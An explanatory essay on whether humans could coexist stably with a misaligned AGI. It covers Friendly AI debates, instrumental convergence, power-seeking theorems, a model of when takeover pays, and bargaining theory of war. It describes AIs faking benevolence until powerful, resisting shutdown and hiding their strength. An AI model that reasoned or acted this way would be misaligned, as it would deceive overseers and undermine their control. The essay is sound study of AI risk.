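# Would a world with a non-Friendly AGI be stable, and what would that mean for human survival?

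## What a non-Friendly AGI is and what makes a world stable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do. A non-Friendly AGI is one whose goals do not include human welfare in the way humans would want. Most researchers now say "misaligned AGI", and "non-Friendly" is the older name. Some writers hold that a world containing such a system cannot be stable. They argue that humans and the machine cannot share the planet for long, either in an armed truce or in some grim but lasting arrangement, and that the situation will soon end with everyone dead. This view combines a claim about how long the situation lasts with a claim about how it ends. It is easy to infer one from the other without noticing, and whether that inference is valid depends a good deal on what "stable" means.

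### Friendly, hostile and indifferent

The capital F comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Because this definition concerns only behaviour, a Friendly AI need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship. The definition also applies at every level of ability above that threshold, which is why Yudkowsky ruled out any solution that works only while the AI is weak or believes something false.

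Defining a benefit is harder, and he admitted that he had not done so. His quick summary included the end of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he said would make sense to other humans but not to a young AI.

Nine years later, the Institute defined Friendly AI by its motives instead of its actions. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described it as AI with benevolent motivations that stay reliably stable while the system improves itself. They changed the definition because nobody can guarantee the results of an agent's interactions with the world, but inspecting the agent might show what it is trying to do. For example, inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue would not prove that it beats Kasparov, but it might prove that the program searches for winning positions rather than losing ones.

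"Non-Friendly" then covers everything else, including the murderous computers of films, an AI with a nearly correct copy of human values that lacks something important, and an AI that is indifferent to humans. The Institute worried mostly about the last kind. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that humans need scarce resources to survive and that AIs may have other uses for them. They dismissed a rebellion by resentful robots as science fiction. A superintelligence (an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) with access to data networks and robotics could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would then probably die as a side effect.

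Yudkowsky's 2001 book illustrates the same idea with an example voiced by a sceptic. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and the AI exterminates humanity by converting the whole Solar System into computing hardware, although the task doesn't mention people. A later version has an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which finds a use for the atoms in human bodies. The economist Caplan (2016) quoted this version from a list of propositions that Yudkowsky had challenged him with. Caplan complained about the list's jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

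An AGI's indifference to humans would not be enough to make it dangerous. Most people are indifferent to ants but don't go out of their way to kill them. A non-Friendly AGI would threaten human survival only if its goals conflicted with what humans need to stay alive, and the definition of "non-Friendly" does not imply that they would. A non-Friendly AGI might also be hard to recognize. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, because being destroyed would prevent it from reaching its goals. If they are right, people could live alongside a non-Friendly AGI for some time while believing it was Friendly.

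### The quarrel of 2010

The Institute was small, but about 600 people attended its second annual summit, according to the magazine Reason (2007), which described the Institute's chief goal as making sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. The Institute's message became severe. In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that in late 2002 he had reviewed his 1997 AI proposals and concluded that the risk he had been willing to run would have killed him and everybody else. He resolved to build nothing until he knew positively that it was safe. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that a small group bound by such a rule was unlikely to build AGI first. He preferred to maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI, since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

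The best-known objection came from Ben Goertzel, who was building an AGI himself. He had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute and still advised it. After commenters on his blog told him that he was about to kill everybody, he replied on 29 October 2010 with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He used "Scary Idea" to mean the view that progress towards advanced AGI, without a design that is provably safe or something close to it, is highly likely to lead to an involuntary end of the human race.

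He could find no clear written argument for the view, so he assembled one from four ideas that he had heard around the Institute:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. A "hard takeoff", in which an AGI repeatedly improves itself and its intelligence grows enormously, is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and humans have little hope of stopping it.
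4. A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably Friendly design is highly likely to end in a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel found the idea about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the rest. Human values seemed robust to him because they had already changed form many times. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He accepted that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but rejected the claim that this was "highly likely". He wrote that showing something frightening is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely. He worried more about nasty people with early AGIs.

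The forum LessWrong, where many of the Institute's supporters wrote, began discussing the essay immediately. Its link post, *Ben Goertzel* (2010), leads to a request dated 1 November 2010, in which a reader asked the Institute to publish its subjective probabilities and the reasoning behind them, so that outsiders could put in their own numbers and see the result. Goertzel agreed that this would be interesting but predicted that the uncertainty about the premises would be too wide for the exercise to support either the Scary Idea or complacency. The argument was still going in January 2012, when Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, set out to list where the Institute and Goertzel agreed and disagreed.

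Goertzel's reconstruction has a gap that neither side dwelt on. The four ideas lead to a powerful system that does not respect humans' right to exist, but not to human extinction. Plenty of powerful states have lived for generations beside neighbours whose right to exist they did not respect. Closing the gap requires a further claim, that humans and such an AGI could not coexist indefinitely. The list can omit this claim because it includes a hard takeoff, which, if fast enough, leaves no period of coexistence. Anyone who expects gradual development, as Goertzel did, has to state the claim and defend it.

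### Equilibrium, robustness, duration

People in this debate have used "unstable" to mean different things. In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* alone, Yudkowsky called whole regions of AI design unstable, and also called his earlier, more reckless selves unstable "in terms of how long they stayed that way". Another commenter worried about an AI whose goals drift after a trillion steps, and another suspected that growing complexity drives any civilisation towards instability and destruction. These can't all be the same property, and it helps to distinguish three properties when considering humans and a misaligned AGI.

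An *equilibrium* is a situation in which no party gains by changing course alone. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* defines the standard version, the Nash equilibrium, by two conditions: each player's action is the best one given what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct. An equilibrium isn't necessarily desirable, and an arms race can be one even if every side would like to be out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how rational players bring about outcomes that perhaps none of them intended.

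*Robustness* is a situation's ability to return to its previous state after a shock. It is always relative to the size and kind of shock, since a situation may absorb small shocks but not large ones, or accidents but not betrayals.

*Duration* is simply how long the situation lasts.

A simple driving game shows that an equilibrium need not be robust. Two drivers approach each other on a road with no rule about sides, and they pass safely if both keep right or both keep left. If each keeps right with probability $p$, then for either driver, keeping right works with probability $p$ and keeping left works with probability $1-p$. At $p = 1$, everybody keeps right and nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. $p = 1/2$ is also an equilibrium, because both sides are equally good and nobody gains by switching. Only the first is robust. If $p$ slips from 1 to 0.9, right is still the better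 choice and drivers go back to it, as they would after any shock that leaves $p$ above $1/2$. But if $p$ moves from 0.5 to 0.51, right becomes slightly better, so drivers who notice keep right more often, and $p$ moves further from $1/2$ instead of returning to it.

Two textbook examples from physics show the difference between equilibrium and robustness. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is in equilibrium because the forces on it balance, and it is robust because it rolls back after any push too weak to send it over the rim. A pencil balanced on its point is also in equilibrium, but it is not robust, because the slightest draught knocks it over.

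How long a state lasts also depends on its surroundings. A ball in a very shallow bowl stays put for a century in a quiet cellar but only a minute on a train. A pencil can stay upright all afternoon if someone steadies it with a finger, but it has no robustness of its own and falls when the person gets tired. A ball creeping down a slope of cold honey is not in equilibrium, yet it may take years to reach the bottom. So we can't infer how long a state will last from whether it is an equilibrium, or infer that it was robust from how long it lasted.

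Nuclear deterrence is a harder test because its players act on beliefs. If each side can still retaliate after a first strike, neither gains by striking, and peace is an equilibrium. But this requires each side's beliefs to be correct. After a false alarm, a government that wrongly thinks missiles are on their way may see firing as its best move. The robustness of deterrence therefore depends on warning systems, the time available to check them and the nerves of a few officers, all of which are left out of the statement that nobody gains by attacking. The United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb from 1949, and no nuclear war has followed. This is good evidence that the yearly risk was not enormous, but much weaker evidence that it was tiny, since a world with a moderate risk would also have had a fair chance of avoiding war.

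The game-theoretic definition treats the players' abilities as fixed. But an AGI that improves itself changes what it can do and what it stands to gain, so an arrangement with humans that was once an equilibrium may become easier to disrupt and eventually stop being one.

### Survival, power and goals

Whether a world is stable depends on which of its features is meant to last. In this debate there are at least three: human survival, the division of power, and the AI's goals. The first can continue when the second ends. The Cold War division of power, which had organised world politics for four decades, ended when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and humanity survived.

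Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine, or a moral code that enforces itself everywhere. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several parties hold significant power and none dominates.

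Bostrom thought that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that once formed it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. Unlike a bad state today, a bad singleton has no rivals to overtake it, no neighbours to invade it and no other country for its citizens to move to. Later writers use the term "lock-in" for an arrangement of power or values so durable that it may last for millions of years. LessWrong's reference entry *Singleton* adds that a singleton does not have to support a civilisation and may obliterate it on coming to power. A planet run by a victorious machine, with no humans on it, could be very stable. The claim that a world with a non-Friendly AGI cannot be stable is therefore wrong about such a planet, if "stable" refers to power. People who make the claim presumably mean that an arrangement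 in which humans share power with such an AGI cannot last.

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that, for most goals, an AI that can foresee the effects of modifying itself should reject changes that would alter its goal. They compared this to Gandhi refusing a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people killed. They found this encouraging because it meant a Friendly AI would stay Friendly. But the same reasoning implies that the paperclip-maker would refuse a change that made it care about people. If the argument holds, we should not count on a non-Friendly AGI becoming Friendlier over time, and its lasting goal would be one of the things that make a world shared with humans hard to sustain. Goertzel doubted that anybody could prove that a practical AGI would never veer far from its initial goal. He suspected that high general intelligence on limited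 hardware requires a nontrivial degree of unpredictability, which would weaken both the hope of guaranteed Friendliness and the fear of permanent unfriendliness.

### The contested period and its exits

It is therefore useful to examine the *contested period*, the time in which a misaligned AGI exists but neither it nor humanity can settle the outcome alone. This period might last an afternoon or a century. It can end in three ways: extinction, in which every human dies; lasting disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lack control over their future; or a safe order, in which people regain secure control or a Friendly AI keeps the peace. Goertzel mentioned one possible form of safe order, an "AGI Nanny" that watches over the human race and stops AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

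Both bad outcomes can happen in more than one way. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about advanced AI, describes AI systems taking control of the future either by accumulating social and economic power or by immediately devising a plan to destroy humanity, and notes that the process may be fast or slow. A slow takeover through the economy need not kill anyone, at least at first.

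Sorting outcomes into extinction, disempowerment and safety is coarse, which is an old objection. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* complained that Yudkowsky's side reasoned as if there were only winning and losing, while the future would more likely offer a continuous range of outcomes; descendants might, for instance, keep some humans around out of historical interest. Another replied that he would call any future in which six billion people die a losing one. Both have a point. If a few thousand people survived in a well-run reserve, this report would count that as disempowerment rather than extinction, even if nearly everyone else had died on the way, and most people would feel that the label misses something. The thread also discussed destructive uploading, which copies a mind into a computer but destroys the brain. Whether that is survival depends on one's view of personal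 identity. The three categories are still useful because the dispute about stability is about whether disempowerment and safety are possible at all.

An *absorbing outcome* is a state that the world does not leave once it has entered it. Extinction is a clear example. The other outcomes are absorbing only if something prevents the world from leaving them. Humans who survive only because a machine allows it may die out later if its plans change, and a safe order may collapse if somebody builds another misaligned AGI and no one can stop them. A singleton in Bostrom's sense, whether Friendly or under human control, could stop them by definition, since it can prevent any threat to itself, but a loose treaty among states might not be able to.

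To discuss how quickly a state ends, we need the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that it ends in a given way, provided it has lasted until then. Life insurers use the same idea. The yearly risk of death at eighty applies to people who have reached eighty, and it is the sum of the risks from heart disease, cancer, falls and other causes. Insurers can use the total to estimate how long people of that age have left, and each cause's share of the total to estimate how likely they are to die of it.

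Likewise, the contested period has a hazard rate for each of its exits, and these rates may all change as the AGI grows stronger or humans learn to contain it. Calling the period unstable means that the rates add up to a high total. Claiming that humans and a misaligned AGI could coexist indefinitely, perhaps under a treaty, means that the total is close to zero and stays there. To judge how the period is likely to end, we also need to know each exit's share of the total.

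A less stable world can be safer for humans. Suppose that humans got much better at detecting a misaligned AGI and shutting it down within a week. The contested period would be less stable because it would end sooner, but humans would be more likely to survive because it would end with the AGI being shut down. Conversely, a long stalemate could be dangerous if its small yearly risk of extinction never goes away. To conclude from instability that humans will soon be extinct, one must therefore also show that extinction is by far the most likely way for the contested period to end. The case for that premise depends on what goals a misaligned AGI would have and what it could do.

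## The argument for quick destruction and its premise about motive

Few people who expect a misaligned AGI to destroy humanity soon have written their argument out in full, as Goertzel complained in 2010. Its strongest version needs five premises:

1. The AGI would achieve more of its goals if humans could no longer control it.
2. Humans and the AGI cannot reach a bargain that would hold.
3. The AGI's advantage over humans grows until it can win a struggle for control.
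4. Having won, the AGI would not keep humans alive.
5. All of this happens fast.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that peace would be precarious, because the AGI would have a reason to end it that no agreement would remove. Premise 3 adds that the contested period will end with the AGI in charge instead of switched off. These three premises support the claim that the world would be unstable. The claim that humans would go extinct also needs premise 4, and only premise 5 supports the claim that this would happen soon.

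A world can satisfy the first three premises and fail the fourth. Suppose an AGI's only final goal is for a certain archive of data to survive as long as possible. Humans might delete the archive, so the AGI gains by taking that ability away from them. It can't rely on a promise, because a later government might break it. As more of the world's factories, power stations and weapons come to run on its software, it becomes able to take over, and it does. It then keeps guarded copies of the archive in a hundred places. It forbids people to build advanced computers but otherwise lets them farm, trade and run their own affairs, since a war of extermination might damage the archive and would remove almost no remaining threat. The contested period ends with humanity alive but permanently powerless. A different AGI in the same position might want the farmland, which could give it a motive to kill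 the people living there.

Published versions of the argument emphasize different premises. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* reaches the same conclusion, an "extinction-level bad" future, whether AI systems destroy humanity rapidly or take control gradually, so a reader could accept it and still expect people to be alive in five hundred years. AI Impacts calls the argument suggestive but not watertight. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) considered the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction, without taking a position on whether it is true. If true, the hypothesis supports premise 4 but not premise 5, because it does not specify how extreme the pursuit would have to be. The essay *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, written in April 2023, is closer to the full argument because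 it predicts that AGI will overtake human scientists almost at once and treat people as both raw material and a threat.

All of these versions depend on premise 1, because an AGI with no reason to remove human control would not threaten it, however strong or fast the AGI became.

### Why different goals favour the same means

Suppose one AGI maximises a company's revenue, another looks for a cure for malaria, and a third wants to cover the Sahara in mosaics. They would disagree completely about what the world should look like. Yet each would do better with more computers, energy and money, would fail if somebody switched it off too early, and would lose if somebody built a rival AGI that wanted the same computers and energy for something else. Humans currently own the computers, hold the off switches and run the laboratories that would build the rivals, so human control is an obstacle to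 all three AGIs, even though none of them has any feelings about humans.

This pattern, in which agents with very different final goals converge on the same means, is called *instrumental convergence*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as the idea's most prominent advocates. Bostrom's thesis is that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual list includes survival, resources, information, better thinking and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Tarsney points out that most of these are forms of power because they increase what an agent can bring about.

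The reasoning assumes very little about the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even without a fear of death, a robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* goes further and finds the danger in plans instead of agents. It imagines someone carrying out a plan picked at random from all possible plans that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. The essay predicts that everybody would very probably die, because plans for such hard tasks succeed more often if they also gather resources and eliminate threats. Nobody picks plans at random, but the essay argues that current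 machine learning produces systems closer to random plans than to the plans of a civilisation of very clever humans. The argument depends mostly on that claim, which is much more contentious than the coffee robot example.

An agent can also want power without wanting to take it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them proposed. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Gaining power at least partly means taking it from others when people want different things and won't give way. Humans presumably wouldn't give way to an AGI that wanted their farmland, so in the cases that matter here, the AGI would likely gain power at their expense.

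### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Sceptics have long suspected that people who describe machines as power-hungry are merely projecting human instincts onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards. When $\gamma$ is near 0, the agent values little beyond the next step, and when it is near 1, the agent values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the agent as much discounted reward as possible.

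Turner and colleagues defined the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can expect starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and did nothing to earn that reward. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of $1/2$, because the agent has only one draw available. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of $2/3$, the average of the larger of two draws.

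Their main results concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, which they count by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward can settle in any one of 100 states, one of which is shutdown. If we assign 100 different rewards to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in 1% of the orders, so in the other 99% the best policy is to avoid it. The theorems extend this to environments with randomness and with loops of states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while survival keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

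The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but real systems rarely behave optimally or observe everything. The proofs also weight every shuffle equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and said they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

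An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), which the philosopher Thorstad reconstructs in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it takes the region's resources whenever they would serve its goals better elsewhere. If it cares about the region, but the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth at most $c$ to it, it still takes the resources whenever this gains more than $c$ elsewhere. Thorstad finds the first result unsurprising, since he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He replies to the second that the designers set how much the agent cares, and they could make it care a great deal about the region where humans live.

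It may be impossible to build a model that is both solvable and realistic enough to test the argument for extinction. Kovarik and colleagues listed what such a model would need. It can't simply contain an action labelled "harm", because the difficulty of specifying such concepts is part of the argument. It must let the agent dismantle nearly anything, and it must contain at least one feature that could help the agent get around restrictions, such as other agents that react to what it does, the ability to copy itself, or safeguards that are part of the world it can tamper with. Each requirement makes the model more complicated, while the models people can solve, such as simple Markov decision processes, tend to be unrealistically simple. We therefore shouldn't infer much from the lack of theorems about extinction.

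### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help achieve a wide range of goals with the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents that do pursue money or power mostly stop well short of world domination. The argument for catastrophe requires what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue something like money or power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

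Thorstad denies that Turner and colleagues' theorems establish this. Resistance to shutdown explains why we couldn't easily stop an AGI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why it would try. And as Turner and colleagues use the word, an agent with more power is better able to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales.

He also attacks the method of counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same method, most reward functions now favour Dreamland over the rest of the world. If the method is sound, engineers can make AGIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would notice that a thousand ways of counting sheep are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

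This seems right as a criticism of the counting, but Dreamland would be a poor safety measure. In the model, nobody can interfere with Dreamland, but real sheep-counting would run on hardware that people own and can unplug, so an AGI that valued Dreamland would still have a reason to secure the hardware.

Thorstad's deepest objection is that shuffling a mind's values reveals little about it if it learned those values. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he is honest by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any likelier to commit one. He thinks the same holds for an AGI that can learn morality and whose training was reasonable, if imperfect.

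One reply is that training itself might favour seeking power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out that seeking power often produces useful results, which trainers then reward, and that punishing the cases they notice could teach a system to seek power discreetly. If this is correct, the danger doesn't depend on shuffling. Thorstad accepts that training will go wrong to some degree, but doubts that it will go wrong enough to create this danger. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned without being dangerous. The known examples of learned goals going astray, such as an agent that hoarded keys instead of using them to open chests, mostly involve very simple systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral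 grounds. The refusal is decent evidence that the model understands the objection, but much weaker evidence about what an AGI would do with a real opportunity to take over.

The argument for quick destruction assumes that a non-Friendly AGI already exists, which removes part of this dispute. Thorstad's doubts about whether training would produce an AGI wholly indifferent to humans are irrelevant if one already exists. But "non-Friendly" also describes an AGI with a nearly correct copy of human values, and the bank-robbery point fully applies to that AGI. It might see the advantages of a takeover and still decide against it.

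Tarsney had already replied to Thorstad's 2024 paper with a more limited defence of convergence. He models an agent whose values are random, though it must care about something, and treats its power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one option widens this range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. However, many options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first, which makes it certain to be satisfied instead of 92% likely. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a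 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of 11%. So we can't say which kind of power an agent will seek unless we know something about its goals.

The difficulty disappears when absolute power is available, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can always get the one it likes best. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts agents' behavior better when they have a good chance of gaining such power than when no one can hope to dominate, unless their prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require great sacrifices. Premise 1 therefore depends partly on premise 3, because the motive to take over grows with the chance of success. Tarsney does not claim that real AGIs will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open how hard alignment will be.

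### Modest and impatient AGIs

How much an AGI gains from a takeover also depends on how far ahead it looks. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, sets out a model simple enough to work by hand. An AGI earns a reward $r$ at every step. While it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability $p$ at each step, after which it earns nothing. It can instead take over, which costs it $C$ and the current step's reward but removes the risk of shutdown for ever. The two policies are worth

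$$V_{\text{cooperate}}=\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)},\qquad V_{\text{takeover}}=\frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}-C.$$

With $r=1$ and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, the formulas give these values:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Value of cooperating | Value of takeover before its cost | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | never pays |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | never pays |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 | 48.7 |
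| 0.999 | 91.0 | 999 | 908 |

The two patient AGIs would give up a great deal to escape human control. The two impatient ones would not take over even if $C=0$, because they value the reward they would miss during the takeover more than the distant security they would gain. With $C=0$, a takeover is worthwhile only if $\gamma > 1/(1+\sqrt{p})$, which is about 0.91 here. If each step is a day, an AGI with $\gamma=0.9$ gives a reward a month away about 4% of the weight of the same reward today.

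Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability $q$ and that failure means immediate shutdown. Even if the attempt has no other downside, the AGI with $\gamma=0.99$ then needs $99q$ to exceed 50.3, which requires a chance of success above about 51%. A patient, misaligned AGI could therefore refrain from attempting a takeover for as long as it expected to fail.

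A deadline weakens the motive further. Suppose an AGI's only goal is to finish designing a bridge by the end of the month, and there is a 1% chance that humans will switch it off before it finishes. If it cooperates, it succeeds 99% of the time. A takeover would have to be more than 99% reliable to improve on that, and would have to leave the AGI enough time to finish the design. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes closed-ended goals such as "have fun tonight" from open-ended ones such as "maximize pleasure", which have no limits in space or time. Extreme amounts of power are much more useful for open-ended goals. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers the possibility that no takeover will be feasible for at least six months. An AI that cares only about a shorter period would then have little reason to prepare for one.

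But a goal that sounds modest can still lead an AI to seek vast resources. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of an AI that must solve a maths problem correctly and uses enormous computing resources to check its answer repeatedly. The bridge designer is safe to live with only if it is content with 99% certainty. If it wants complete certainty, and a takeover becomes easy and almost riskless, the last 1% could be reason enough to attempt one. People also want AIs for long projects, and training on such projects may produce AIs that plan further ahead.

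AI Impacts is more hopeful about what the market will demand. Horses pursue goals only mildly, and are plausibly worth far more to their owners than horses that zealously optimised for something. Useful AGIs might be similar. But the argument for quick destruction isn't about mild AGIs, and one ambitious AGI would be enough to make premise 1 true.

In Saklakov's model, a patient AGI's only motive for taking over is the risk of shutdown. If humans never shut it down ($p=0$), an AGI with $\gamma=0.99$ gets 100 by cooperating and at most 99 by taking over, so it has no reason to fight. This result assumes that the AGI would earn no more per step by ruling the world than by obeying humans. If control doubled the reward, a takeover would be worth 198 before its cost, and a promise never to switch the AGI off would not be enough to prevent one. Humans would have to offer it a share of what it could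 take, and each side would have to trust the other to keep its word.

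## Why humans and a misaligned AGI might fail to keep the peace

An AGI that would gain from escaping human control still might not fight to do so. States often want what their neighbours have, but they usually bargain instead of invading. Premise 2 of the argument for quick destruction holds that humans and the AGI could not reach a lasting bargain. Conflicting goals alone don't establish this, and political scientists have spent three decades working out what else leads rational opponents to war.

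### Why war needs an explanation

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the fact that war kills people and destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on a settlement. He complained that the usual explanations for war ignore this. The lack of a world government explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose to when a settlement would leave both better off. Even a state that expects to gain from a war might gain more from a settlement.

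Suppose humans and a misaligned AGI both want control of the world's resources, which yield 1 unit of value per period. Each side values the next period at 0.9 of the present one, the period after that at 0.81, and so on, so keeping everything forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. If they fight, each side loses 0.5 units once, and the winner takes everything. If humans would win with probability 0.7, war is worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.5 = 6.5$ to them and $0.3 \times 10 - 0.5 = 2.5$ to the AGI. Those values add up to 9, but without a war there are 10 units to share. If humans take 7 and the AGI takes 3, each gets more than it could expect from war. This holds even if the AGI cares nothing for humans, as long as war destroys some value.

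Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational opponents might fail to reach such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it. He was less convinced by a third reason, that some things can't be divided.

Control over an AGI's off-switch looks indivisible, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that indivisibility is really a commitment problem too. Humans and the AGI could draw lots for complete control, with humans winning 70% of the time. The draw would be worth 7 to humans and 3 to the AGI, which is better than war for both. However, the loser would have no reason to accept the result if it could still fight.

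### Hidden strength

Suppose humans don't know how strong the AGI is. It might have a 30% chance of winning a war, or it might have found weaknesses in their defences that raise its chance to 60%. War is worth 2.5 to the weak version and 5.5 to the strong one. If humans offer 5.5, they are sure of peace and keep 4.5. If they offer 2.5, the weak version accepts and they keep 7.5, but the strong version fights, which leaves them with an expected 3.5. At even odds, the low offer leaves humans with 5.5 on average, which is more than 4.5, so they make it and have a 50% chance of war. They would make the high offer only if they were at least 75% sure the AGI was strong.

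The AGI can't convince humans of its strength by announcing it, because a weak AGI would make the same announcement. Proving its strength might leave it worse off than staying silent. If it revealed a flaw in the power grid's software, for example, humans would fix the flaw.

Better diplomacy would not remove the problem. In their survey *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) distinguish uncertainty about how much each side minds fighting from uncertainty about who would win. If only the first kind is present, a mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to the known odds of victory, and both sides will accept. If the odds are private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if a court could perfectly enforce the treaty. A strong side has to get more than a weak one, so a weak side gains by posing as strong unless doing so risks war.

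The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that this problem would be unusually bad between humans and AIs. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. AIs often behave unpredictably in new situations, and people can't easily work out their plans by examining their inner workings. The weapons would be unfamiliar, since germs and nerve gas don't harm computers, and neither side would have earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from.

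Difficulty in predicting who would win does not by itself cause war, since two sides can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. But Goldstein gives reasons to expect disagreement. AIs may analyse evidence differently from humans, and people who think of AIs as docile tools may put their own chance of victory at 100%. In the example, if humans believed that and the AGI correctly put its own chance at 30%, humans would demand at least 9.5 and the AGI at least 2.5, which together is more than there is to share.

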